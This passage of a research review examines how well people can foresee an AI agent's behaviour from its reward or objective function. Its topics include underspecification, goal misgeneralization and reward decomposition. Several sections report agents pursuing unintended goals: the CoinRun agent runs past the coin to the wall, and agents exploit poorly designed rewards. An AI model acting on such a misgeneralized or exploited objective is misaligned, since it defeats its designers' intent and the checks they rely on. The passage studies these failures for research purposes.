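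Real models with similar scores often agree far more than the theoretical minimum. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built many new models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. These models agreed substantially more often than the theoretical minimum. Singh and Castillo had required that no unfavourable fact could lower a person's risk score, which probably limited how much the models could disagree.

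This level of agreement also suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 180 of 1,000 cases, close to the maximum of 200. If they disagree on far fewer, many of their mistakes must overlap, perhaps because some people's futures are hard to predict from the recorded facts.

QUESTO could easily show the loan officer how much a decision depends on the choice of forest, since it already has predictions from 100 forests for every test row. Suppose 40 forests score within a point of the best one, which predicts refusal for an applicant. If 38 of the 40 also predict refusal, the officer can reasonably say that the decision follows from the data and the goals. If only 17 do, the applicant was unlucky in which forest scored highest. Singh and Castillo suggest resolving such disagreements in the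 individual's favour, by giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour afterwards

Models with the same score can differ much more when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The data and the objective don't determine which of these models training produces, so the result depends on details such as the random numbers the program uses.

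Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the number of people each infected person infects per day when almost nobody is immune, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people, I, grows at this rate:

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

The early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the difference is 0.2, and it is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, so even a perfect score on that data can't show which forecast is right. But each infected person infects up to β × D others, which is 3 in the first version and 1.4 in the second. As a result, the model predicts that about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first version and under 5% in the second.

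D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. On ordinary photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones.

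Pairs of copies gave different answers for 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied positions and settings. For ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, the figure was about 25%. Part of the increase arose because the copies were right about only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs, and two wrong answers often differ when there are many possible labels. But the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet also varied more than chance would explain, so some copies were better than others at handling unusual views.

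D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions, again changing only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test images, so a hospital using that camera could not have told from the standard test scores which version to use.

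This is a good argument for letting users add terms to an objective function. If many forests are equally accurate on ordinary applications, the officer could add a term for accuracy on applications from a recession year and choose a forest that does well on both. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy. The score would then give the officer more information about the chosen forest, because it would include a direct test of something the officer cares about. The officer would still have to think of the test and find suitable data.

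### Policies with nearly the same scores

Showing a separate score for every objective gives the user more information than a single total, but two policies with similar scores on each objective can still behave differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such cases by searching a set of policies on a Pareto front for neighbours that behave very differently.

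The main example is a game in which a submarine searches for treasure on a grid. The two objectives are to collect valuable treasure and to reach it quickly. In the left-right version, there is treasure on both sides of the starting point, so one policy can go left and another right while earning almost the same scores. If the submarine were a naval vessel and the waters on the left belonged to a hostile country, the choice of direction would matter more than any difference in the scores. The designer could add an objective for staying out of those waters, but only after realizing it was needed.

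To compare behaviour, Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy. A neural network turns the sequence of situations and actions in each run into three numbers, so that similar runs end up close together, and the program averages these numbers for each policy. Every pair of policies then has a distance in behaviour and a distance in scores:

ρ = (distance in behaviour) / (distance in scores)

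They define objective-behaviour misalignment as a mismatch between distance in score and distance in behaviour. Some pairs of policies have similar scores but behave differently, or the reverse. Among pairs with similar scores, ρ varies a lot, and a large ρ means the two policies behave differently. The definition doesn't imply that either policy is doing anything wrong, which people have to judge for themselves.

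Two further measures summarize how well the neighbourhoods match. Continuity falls when policies that are close in scores are far apart in behaviour, and trustworthiness falls when policies that are close in behaviour are far apart in scores. Mone and colleagues look at each policy's two nearest neighbours, which gives this formula for N policies:

continuity = 1 − Σ(r − 2) / (N(2N − 7))

The sum covers each policy's two nearest neighbours in scores, except those also among its two nearest in behaviour. Each r is the neighbour's rank by closeness in behaviour, so a neighbour that ranks tenth adds 8 to the sum. Trustworthiness uses the same formula with scores and behaviour swapped. If scores and behaviour were unrelated, both measures would be about 0.5.

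| Task | Objectives | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, left-right | Treasure, time | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, smooth | Treasure, time | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | Speed, low effort | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper | Forward progress, jump height, low effort | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the left-right game, the scores were therefore no better than chance at showing which policies behaved alike. In the smooth version, the treasures lie along a single descending curve, so going further earns more but takes longer. There, the scores showed almost perfectly which policies behaved alike. Mone and colleagues had designed the two games to produce these extremes. To confirm that the neural network was working, they counted the submarine's moves in each direction, and these counts grouped the policies in nearly the same way.

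HalfCheetah and Hopper are more informative because they are standard tests that other researchers designed. Mone and colleagues trained 80 policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, and 160 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. By the formula, a Hopper policy's nearest neighbours in scores were on average about eight places too low in the behaviour ranking, compared with less than one place for HalfCheetah. Someone who had watched one policy could usually expect its neighbours on the front to move similarly.

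The exceptions were at particular places on the front. Hopper policies 50 and 51 have similar scores but move in clearly different ways on video. Mone and colleagues report that policy 50 lunges forward with large, forceful actions, while policy 51 stays more upright and moves more smoothly. A table in their appendix instead describes policy 50 as rigid and straight, so the difference may be easier to see than to describe. In another neighbouring pair, one policy makes aggressive jumps and often loses its balance, while the other makes smaller, safer movements. The most suspicious HalfCheetah pair, by contrast, looked almost the same on video.

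A high average is evidence that scores on several objectives can be a good guide to behaviour. But a user chooses one policy, and the average can't show whether that policy is an exception. Also, all the policies for each robot came from a single training run, so the results don't show how much a policy would change if somebody trained it again with the same weights. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers suggest that its behaviour could change quite a lot in unfamiliar conditions.

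*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies that learned by imitating the same expert, and verifies that they behave identically on the task but represent it differently inside. When conditions change, combining several of these policies can work better than using one alone, which suggests that their internal differences then affect what they do.

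### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn a different goal from the one its reward function describes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives the standard example. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

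Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same rewards, so the agent could not have learned from the rewards which one its designers meant. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one, and so earns little reward.

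An interactive display of the reward function would have correctly shown "coin: 10 points", and the agent's training score would also have been high. A user who reasoned as in the airport example would have predicted that the agent would go to the coin wherever it was. That prediction would have been wrong on most of the new levels, because the agent was competent but was pursuing a different goal that had led it along the same route in training.

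Even the agent's own estimates of future reward were misleading. Like many such systems, it had a policy, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, because the policy had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

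More varied training can prevent this. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

Other tasks need more variety in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. A task with keys and chests needed about the same share, while a third task needed only about 1%.

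They also prove that a high average reward can't rule out the wrong goal. Suppose the best possible reward in each maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner still averages at least 0.99. On a display that shows only the average, it would look almost identical to a mouse that goes to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. They call this shortfall regret:

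regret = (best possible reward in this maze) − (reward the agent earned)

A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the program gives it more mazes of that kind. In the task with cheese in the corner, this worked even when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In the task with keys and chests, however, one version of the method did worse than standard training because the program's estimate of the best possible reward was poor. The method also needs a correct reward for the unusual mazes and a way to find or create them. Still, it would be useful for a display to show the mazes with the highest regret beside the average, so that a user could see the mouse standing in an empty corner.

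Behaviour in new situations also depends on what an agent learned before it was trained on its latest objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with a new object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

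Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Agents kept favouring colours and shapes rewarded in the first stage, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. In a larger set of 298 agents, a simple mathematical model predicted the choices better from the whole training history than from the last objective alone. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse.

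A display of the current reward function would therefore leave out part of what a user needs to predict an agent like this. A list of earlier objectives would help, but the user would also need to know which features the agent learns most readily. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. People would have trouble guessing such preferences from the objectives, but Brown and Young's model shows that they can be learned by studying many similar agents.

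### Different rewards, same behaviour

The opposite also happens, and two reward functions that look quite different can lead to the same behaviour. Michaud and colleagues cite a well-known case called potential shaping, which adds two terms to a reward function R:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s the situation before it and s′ the situation after it. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The best policy stays the same whichever Φ the designer chooses.

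This is because the added terms almost all cancel. Suppose a coin worth 10 points is three steps away, there is no discount, and Φ is minus the number of steps to the coin. The agent earns 1 extra point for every step towards the coin and loses 1 for every step away. If it walks straight there, it earns 3 + 10 = 13. If it takes one step back and then four forward, it earns −1 + 4 + 10 = 13. The extra rewards add up to 3 points on every route to the coin, so they can't make one route better than another. With a discount, the terms still cancel to leave an amount that depends only on where the agent started, provided that Φ is zero at the end.

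A user who saw both reward functions could easily misjudge them. The second has the same best behaviour as the first, although it appears to add a new goal, staying close to the coin. Removing only the penalty for stepping away would let the agent earn unlimited points by walking back and forth, even though this looks like a smaller change. The result applies only to the best policy. Real agents rarely learn a perfect policy, and rewards at every step may help them learn faster, so two agents with limited training could still behave differently.

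Selection objectives have a simpler version of the same effect, as when every weight above about 0.55 on Critical selected forest A.

Michaud and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned a reward function from examples. In a small grid world, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal square and covered it, and 0 otherwise. The network learned to reproduce these rewards. To find out how, the researchers tested it on situations that could never occur in the game. When they removed the goal square, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal square, the output stayed near 0 even when the agent reached one of them. The network had apparently learned to give a reward whenever no goal square was visible, which in the original game happened only when the agent was standing on the goal.

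They then trained agents in a world with two goal squares, where the learned rewards were clearly wrong. Reaching a goal now earned about 0, and being anywhere else earned slightly less. But reaching a goal was still the best option, and agents trained on these rewards did almost as well as agents trained on the true ones.

Watching those agents would have given no sign of a problem, but examining the reward function revealed one. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the world also contained an object that removed every goal square when touched, an agent trained on the learned rewards would head for that object and never reach a goal.

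## Whether people can foresee behaviour from a reward function

To predict an agent's behaviour from its reward function, a person has to work out which behaviour would earn the most reward over time, and then whether training is likely to find it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in very small artificial worlds.

One of these is a game called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The aim is to spend as few of the 200 steps as possible hungry, so a good agent eats until it gets thirsty, goes to drink, and comes back.

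The reward function consists of four numbers, which are the rewards for a step on which the agent is, in order, hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, or neither. The function (0, 0, 1, 1) matches the aim exactly, because it rewards the agent only on steps when it is not hungry.

### Judging each state separately

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted function and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the real aim. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%)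 rewarded the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts.

The size of the grid may have mattered. The first 12 participants had 36 squares, and four passed the harder test. Booth and colleagues then switched to 16 squares because people were struggling, and ten of the remaining 18 passed. Every available algorithm could learn from the reward function (0, 0, 1, 1), but 97% of participants wrote a more elaborate one.

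Participants talked through their decisions as they worked, and 83% of them judged each state separately by how good it was. One participant, P25, ranked the states from best to worst and assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy for this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

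Adding up the rewards shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. The agent can expect to eat about ten times before it gets thirsty, which earns a little under 9 points. It then walks nine steps back to the water while hungry and thirsty, losing about 9 points. On its way back to the food, it may get thirsty and have to turn round. An agent that stays at the water avoids these losses and earns 0.3 points on most steps.

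Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own function, (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), gives half a point for that state and fails when the food and water are far apart.

A row of sliders would probably encourage the same mistake, because it presents the numbers separately. It might help to show beside the sliders the total reward that a few simple strategies would earn over 200 steps, such as staying at the water or going back and forth to the food. P25 could then have seen that staying at the water would earn more.

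### The same reward function with different training

Even a person who correctly calculates the best policy can be wrong about what the trained agent will do. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed free of hunger during training. They then lowered the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the new ranking and the old one was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

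The learning algorithm also affects behaviour. The best policy for (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) is the intended one, at least when the food and water are close together. Across 30 training runs, agents trained with an algorithm called DDQN averaged about 28 hunger-free steps per game. Agents trained on the same reward function with A2C, another common algorithm, averaged about three. These averages include the early games, so part of the gap may come from slower learning, but a display of the reward function would not have shown it.

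Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants "overfit" their reward functions, meaning that a function the participant had tried and discarded did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is lenient because people had tried about four functions each, which gave a discarded one several chances to win by luck. Participant P20's case looks more serious, because with DDQN the discarded function led to an average of about 28 hunger-free steps per game and the submitted one to 0.2.

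### Choosing between two reward functions

Recognizing a good reward function might be easier than writing one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, with 11 practitioners and the same game. Participants were told that an expert had ranked 12 recorded games. They saw two reward functions at a time and were asked to choose the one that better matched the expert's wishes. They could watch clips of all 12 games while they decided. The expert was fictional, and the ranking was based on the number of hunger-free steps.

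To find the right answers, the researchers trained agents on both functions, using three algorithms and many different settings. The better function was the one whose agents spent more time free of hunger. Each participant made four choices in each of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload rating (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two functions | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
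| The functions and an alignment score for each | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| The functions, the scores and a plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The differences in time were not statistically significant, but those in accuracy and workload were.

When shown only the functions, six of the 11 participants (55%) did no better than chance, getting at most two of their four choices right. If everyone had guessed, about 69% would have done that badly, so the group was not far ahead of guessing. Still, the participants together made about 44 choices in each condition, and guessing would produce a group score of at least 65% less than 5% of the time, so they probably learned something from reading the functions.

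Some people seem able to predict behaviour from a reward function. At least three participants got all four choices right from the functions alone, while random guessing would usually produce at most one such participant. One of the three, P2, still called it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

In 11 of the 12 pairs, the two functions led to very different behaviour. Agents trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52 hunger-free steps, while agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two. For example, (−5, 0, 3.25, 5) and (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5) differ only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which an agent can collect by standing at the water. Agents trained on the first averaged 32 hunger-free steps, and agents trained on the second averaged one. In all 12 pairs, the better function had the lower second number, so a participant who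 followed P23's warning could have chosen correctly every time by comparing that number alone.

The right answers depend partly on how the researchers trained the agents. One of the worse functions was (−0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1), which led to about one hunger-free step per game. Booth and colleagues' DDQN agents learned reasonably well from an almost identical function, so a practitioner used to DDQN could have chosen it for good reasons.

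This study required participants to judge what an objective would lead to, which the QUESTO and CACTUS studies did not. But participants only had to say which function would train better agents on average, not what an agent would do in a given situation, such as when it becomes thirsty one step away from the food.

Participants couldn't have predicted a particular agent's behaviour from the average, either. For the function that averaged 32 hunger-free steps, the standard deviation was 43. A spread that wide suggests roughly a third of the agents learned the game well and most of the others hardly learned it at all. A participant could correctly pick this function as the better of the two and still wrongly expect a particular agent to find the food.

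People may usually be better at predicting behaviour from a reward function than the Hungry-Thirsty results suggest. Muslimani and colleagues chose the task partly because practitioners were already known to struggle with it, and someone who designs rewards for a self-driving car can draw on years of experience with traffic. But a real driving task involves far more than four numbers and 16 squares. If experts often misjudge a reward function this small, they are unlikely to foresee the effects of a much larger one just by reading it.

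### What the alignment score measures

The score that helped participants so much is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of one run, with everything the agent did and what happened. To calculate the coefficient, a person ranks several trajectories, and a program ranks the same ones by the total reward each would earn. The program then goes through every pair of trajectories and checks whether the two rankings agree on which is better. If there are no ties, the formula is:

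coefficient = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards but not the best policy, does not change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation.

In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. A risky trip with a 90% chance of going safely and a 10% chance of a crash earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The reward function therefore ranks the risky trip above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked than take a 10% risk of crashing.

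Four options make six pairs. The rankings match on five of them and differ on whether the risky trip is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. If the penalty for a crash were more than 90 points instead of 50, the risky trip would score below 0 on average, and the coefficient would rise to 1.

The coefficient doesn't show which pair is wrong or how much the error matters. A reward function that ranked staying parked above a safe trip and got everything else right would also score 0.67. But an agent that followed it would never leave the parking space, while an agent that followed the first function would accept a 10% risk of a crash rather than stay parked.

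In the study, participants could choose the function with the higher score without thinking about the four numbers. The score was a strong hint because it came from the number of hunger-free steps, which also determined the right answers. Ten of the 11 participants voted for a condition with a score as the best for understanding the reward functions. The researchers didn't test whether the score had improved understanding by taking it away and giving people new pairs.

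People may have learned more from the plot than from the score. The plot showed where the expert and the reward function had each ranked a sample of the recorded games, and P5 said it revealed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". The plot had little room to improve people's choices, which were already 93% correct.

For choosing a reward function, though, the coefficient seems very useful. Someone has to rank some trajectories but doesn't have to write down the correct reward function, and a dozen trajectories may be enough. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. The times in the table don't include the time spent ranking.

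### Knowing the weights and knowing the policy

One way to explain a reward function to a person is to list its features (the things it rewards or penalizes) and their weights, as an interactive objective function does. Another is to show examples of the behaviour it leads to. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, compare these approaches and warn that people who know all the weights may still be unable to work out the robot's plan.

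Later work supports treating these as separate kinds of knowledge. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward function matches an agent's. A factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, found two components, one for agreement about features and weights and one for agreement about the behaviour that follows from them.

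Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) used one measure of each kind in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. For the first, participants ranked features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that appear in both the true ranking and the participant's, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a robot's reward function gives the most weight to avoiding people, then laptops, then the table, and a participant swaps the last two. The rankings share two comparisons and contain four distinct comparisons in total, so the score is 0.5.

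For the second measure, participants drew the best route they could find through a grid, and the researchers compared its total reward with those of the best and worst possible routes:

score = 1 − (best − participant's) / (best − worst)

If the best route earns 4 points, the worst earns −4 and the participant's earns 2, the score is 0.75.

A person could memorize all four numbers in P25's reward function, rank them correctly and still wrongly expect the agent to look for food. After watching the agent drink for 200 steps, someone could predict its next move without knowing any of the numbers.

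Listing the weights is still a good way to explain a reward function, at least when people have time to study them. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared many ways of explaining reward functions with different numbers of features. More features increased people's workload and reduced their understanding, but giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, which is encouraging for tools like QUESTO.

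However, complete or nearly complete information went with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective. With complex reward functions, they also lowered the workload, and people rated them more highly. A user with 15 sliders might therefore be better off with four groups that expand on request, although the experiment didn't test sliders.

The 2023 study examined this trade-off more closely. Participants saw a 5 × 5 grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. They were given a coloured map that merged the squares into one to eight regions, rather than the exact rewards. More regions generally made the map more complex. The researchers also measured each map's distortion, the average squared error from guessing a square's reward from its region. For a region with squares worth 0.6 and 0.8, the best guess is 0.7 and the error is 0.01,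 while for a region with squares worth −1 and 1, the best guess is 0 and the error is 1.

After the researchers excluded incomplete and careless responses, 45 people remained. As distortion rose, people became worse at ranking the features, with correlations of −0.83 when the rewards were random and −0.97 when they fell steadily with distance from one square. Their routes also got worse, with weaker correlations of −0.68 and −0.63. More complex maps were clearly associated with a higher workload only when the rewards were random.

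Unsurprisingly, people rank rewards better when they have a more accurate map of them. The weaker results for routes are more interesting, because people have to use the map to plan a route. In a second experiment, also with 45 usable responses, the reward depended on colour, and people planned a route to collect coloured samples. More distorted maps still went with worse rankings, but distortion did not correlate significantly with route quality.

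Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the colour maps were harder to read. People also had the extra step of looking up each colour's value before they could plan a route. Either way, an explanation that helped people understand the rewards did not reliably help them work out what to do.

Even the route question is easier than predicting what a trained agent will do. It tests whether a person can find a good policy for a stated reward on 25 squares. An agent that has learned the wrong goal, like the one that ran past the coin in CoinRun, would not follow the route a well-informed participant would draw.

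### Naming the uncertain part

A robot can also learn its reward function from people's demonstrations, and an explanation can then show which part of the reward is unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their program looks for features that vary like this and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

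Twelve people tested the idea by guiding a real robot arm. They knew the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. In one condition, the robot asked for a demonstration. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers had chosen this feature in advance, so the robot always named the right one.

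Demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot had named the feature. In that condition, the quality of the movements that the new reward function would select rose by 0.021, on a scale where the best and worst available movements are 1 point apart. It fell by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. Average workload ratings were similar in all three conditions, at 25.6, 28.1 and 28.3. Merker and colleagues point out that participants had to push the same arm through the same motion each time.

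The improvement also depended on the learning program. When the robot had named a feature, the program treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. Without this adjustment, the reward function got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When the researchers made the same adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Only 12 people took part, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from better demonstrations, but much of the gain seems to have come from how the program used them.

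After watching the robot's attempt, people often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though they knew all four goals. This finding is perhaps more relevant to interactive objective functions, because someone who watches a video of a trained agent and then adjusts a slider also has to work backwards from the behaviour to the part of the objective that needs changing.

Naming the feature showed participants which part of the reward was unclear, but not what kind of correction the robot needed. When the robot was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some participants showed it how to keep a safe working distance, while others moved it as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

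Showing two versions of the same movement with their rewards could make it clearer which behaviour a reward function encourages. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, describes a program that generates such pairs. In one example, a car that drives straight ahead earns 4 points and an altered version that swerves earns 2, which suggests that the reward function discourages swerving. A statistical model standing in for a human learner learned a good deal about the reward function from these pairs, but not everything. Wehner did not test whether people would learn as much.

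## Showing what the model has learned about each objective

A display of the reward function can't show an agent's mistakes, because it contains only what the designer wrote. Some methods keep the designer's list of objective terms but show beside each one how much of that reward the trained agent predicts it will receive, whether or not the prediction is correct.

### Splitting an agent's expectations by objective

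Q(s, a) is an agent's estimate of the total future reward from an action. Because it is a single number, it doesn't show why the agent prefers one action to another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) gives the example of a racing car that swerves. The Q-values don't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

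With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate estimate for each objective term and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Suppose a driving agent earns points for distance, pays a small cost for fuel and loses 100 points in a collision. It is behind a slow lorry, and its estimates (which are invented) look like this:

| Term | Overtake | Stay behind | Advantage of staying |
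|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Fuel | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Collisions | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | +3 |

The agent stays behind the lorry. A program can draw these numbers as bars, or only the differences in the last column. When there are many terms, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the advantage of 4 on collisions outweighs the disadvantage of 3 on distance, so the explanation can leave out fuel. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a real example from the video game Gopher, where moving left, compared with moving left and firing, had an advantage of 0.396 on the gopher term and a disadvantage of 0.047 on the ground term.

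A display of the weights would show a penalty of 100 for a collision. If we ignore any discount for later rewards, the bar of −5 shows that the agent acts as if overtaking led to a collision about 5% of the time. If the true figure were 1%, the bar should be −1, and overtaking would have the higher total, 6 to 5. The agent's caution would then be a mistake that nobody could find by reading the reward function.

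Sliders on the bars could let a reader change the weight of each objective. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) keeps the weights separate from the estimates, so a program can add up the bars again for any weights. Tripling the weight on distance would put overtaking ahead by 22 to 19. But the estimates assume that the agent keeps driving as it does now. An agent retrained with the new weights would drive differently later on, and all its bars could change.

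A program can also divide the estimates by time, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes. If most of the −5 falls within the next few seconds, it relates to this manoeuvre rather than the rest of the journey. *TalkToAgent* (2025) offers both kinds of split and uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code so that the function returns each term separately.

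### When the bars describe a different agent

Even accurate arithmetic can produce misleading bars. After each step in training, the program moves the estimate for each term towards a target:

target = (reward received on this term) + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount. The result depends on which next action, a′, the program assumes. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods:

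| Method | Next action it assumes | What the bars describe |
|---|---|---|
| drQ | The one with the highest total | The trained agent |
| HRA | The one that is best for this term alone | An agent that pursues only this term from then on |
| SARSA | The one the agent takes in training, including random ones | The agent while it was still exploring |

drQ provably learns the correct estimates for every term if it stores them in a table and trains for long enough. Neural networks have no such guarantee, but in a small grid world a neural version's estimates came very close to the correct ones.

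HRA failed in the same grid world. The agent stood just below a treasure and only had to move up to end the game, but it kept walking into the adjacent wall until time ran out. Its bars showed that it expected extra gold from every move that didn't end the game. The estimate for gold was calculated as if the agent would collect the gold next, but the agent chose its moves by the total estimate and never went to get it.

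Users can spot some errors without knowing anything about the learning method. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive estimates for terms that could only be penalties. They traced this to the program that adjusts the network, which produced small positive values early in training. Later updates amplified those values. MacGlashan and colleagues saw the estimated crash penalty drift above zero in the same game. When they forced it to stay negative, the agent landed no better, but the bars were easier to read.

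A more general check is to compare each bar with the reward the agent later receives. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the estimate for the landing bonus stayed flat after touchdown, although the bonus was getting closer. The simulator waited many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent's inputs did not change during that time. Adding an input for the time since the spacecraft stopped moving clearly improved the estimates.

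The same check would have shown that the CoinRun agent's estimates were false, since they peaked beside the end wall whether or not a coin was there. But it would not have shown where the agent would go, because a separate policy chose its actions. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that estimates and decisions are less closely linked in agents that learn their policies directly from the rewards they collect.

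### Tall bars and decisive bars

A tall bar may have no effect on a decision. If the driving agent's predicted loss from traffic jams were 50 points for every action, that bar would be the tallest on the screen but would not affect whether the agent overtook. Similarly, a heavily weighted goal doesn't affect the choice between candidate forests if they all score the same on it.

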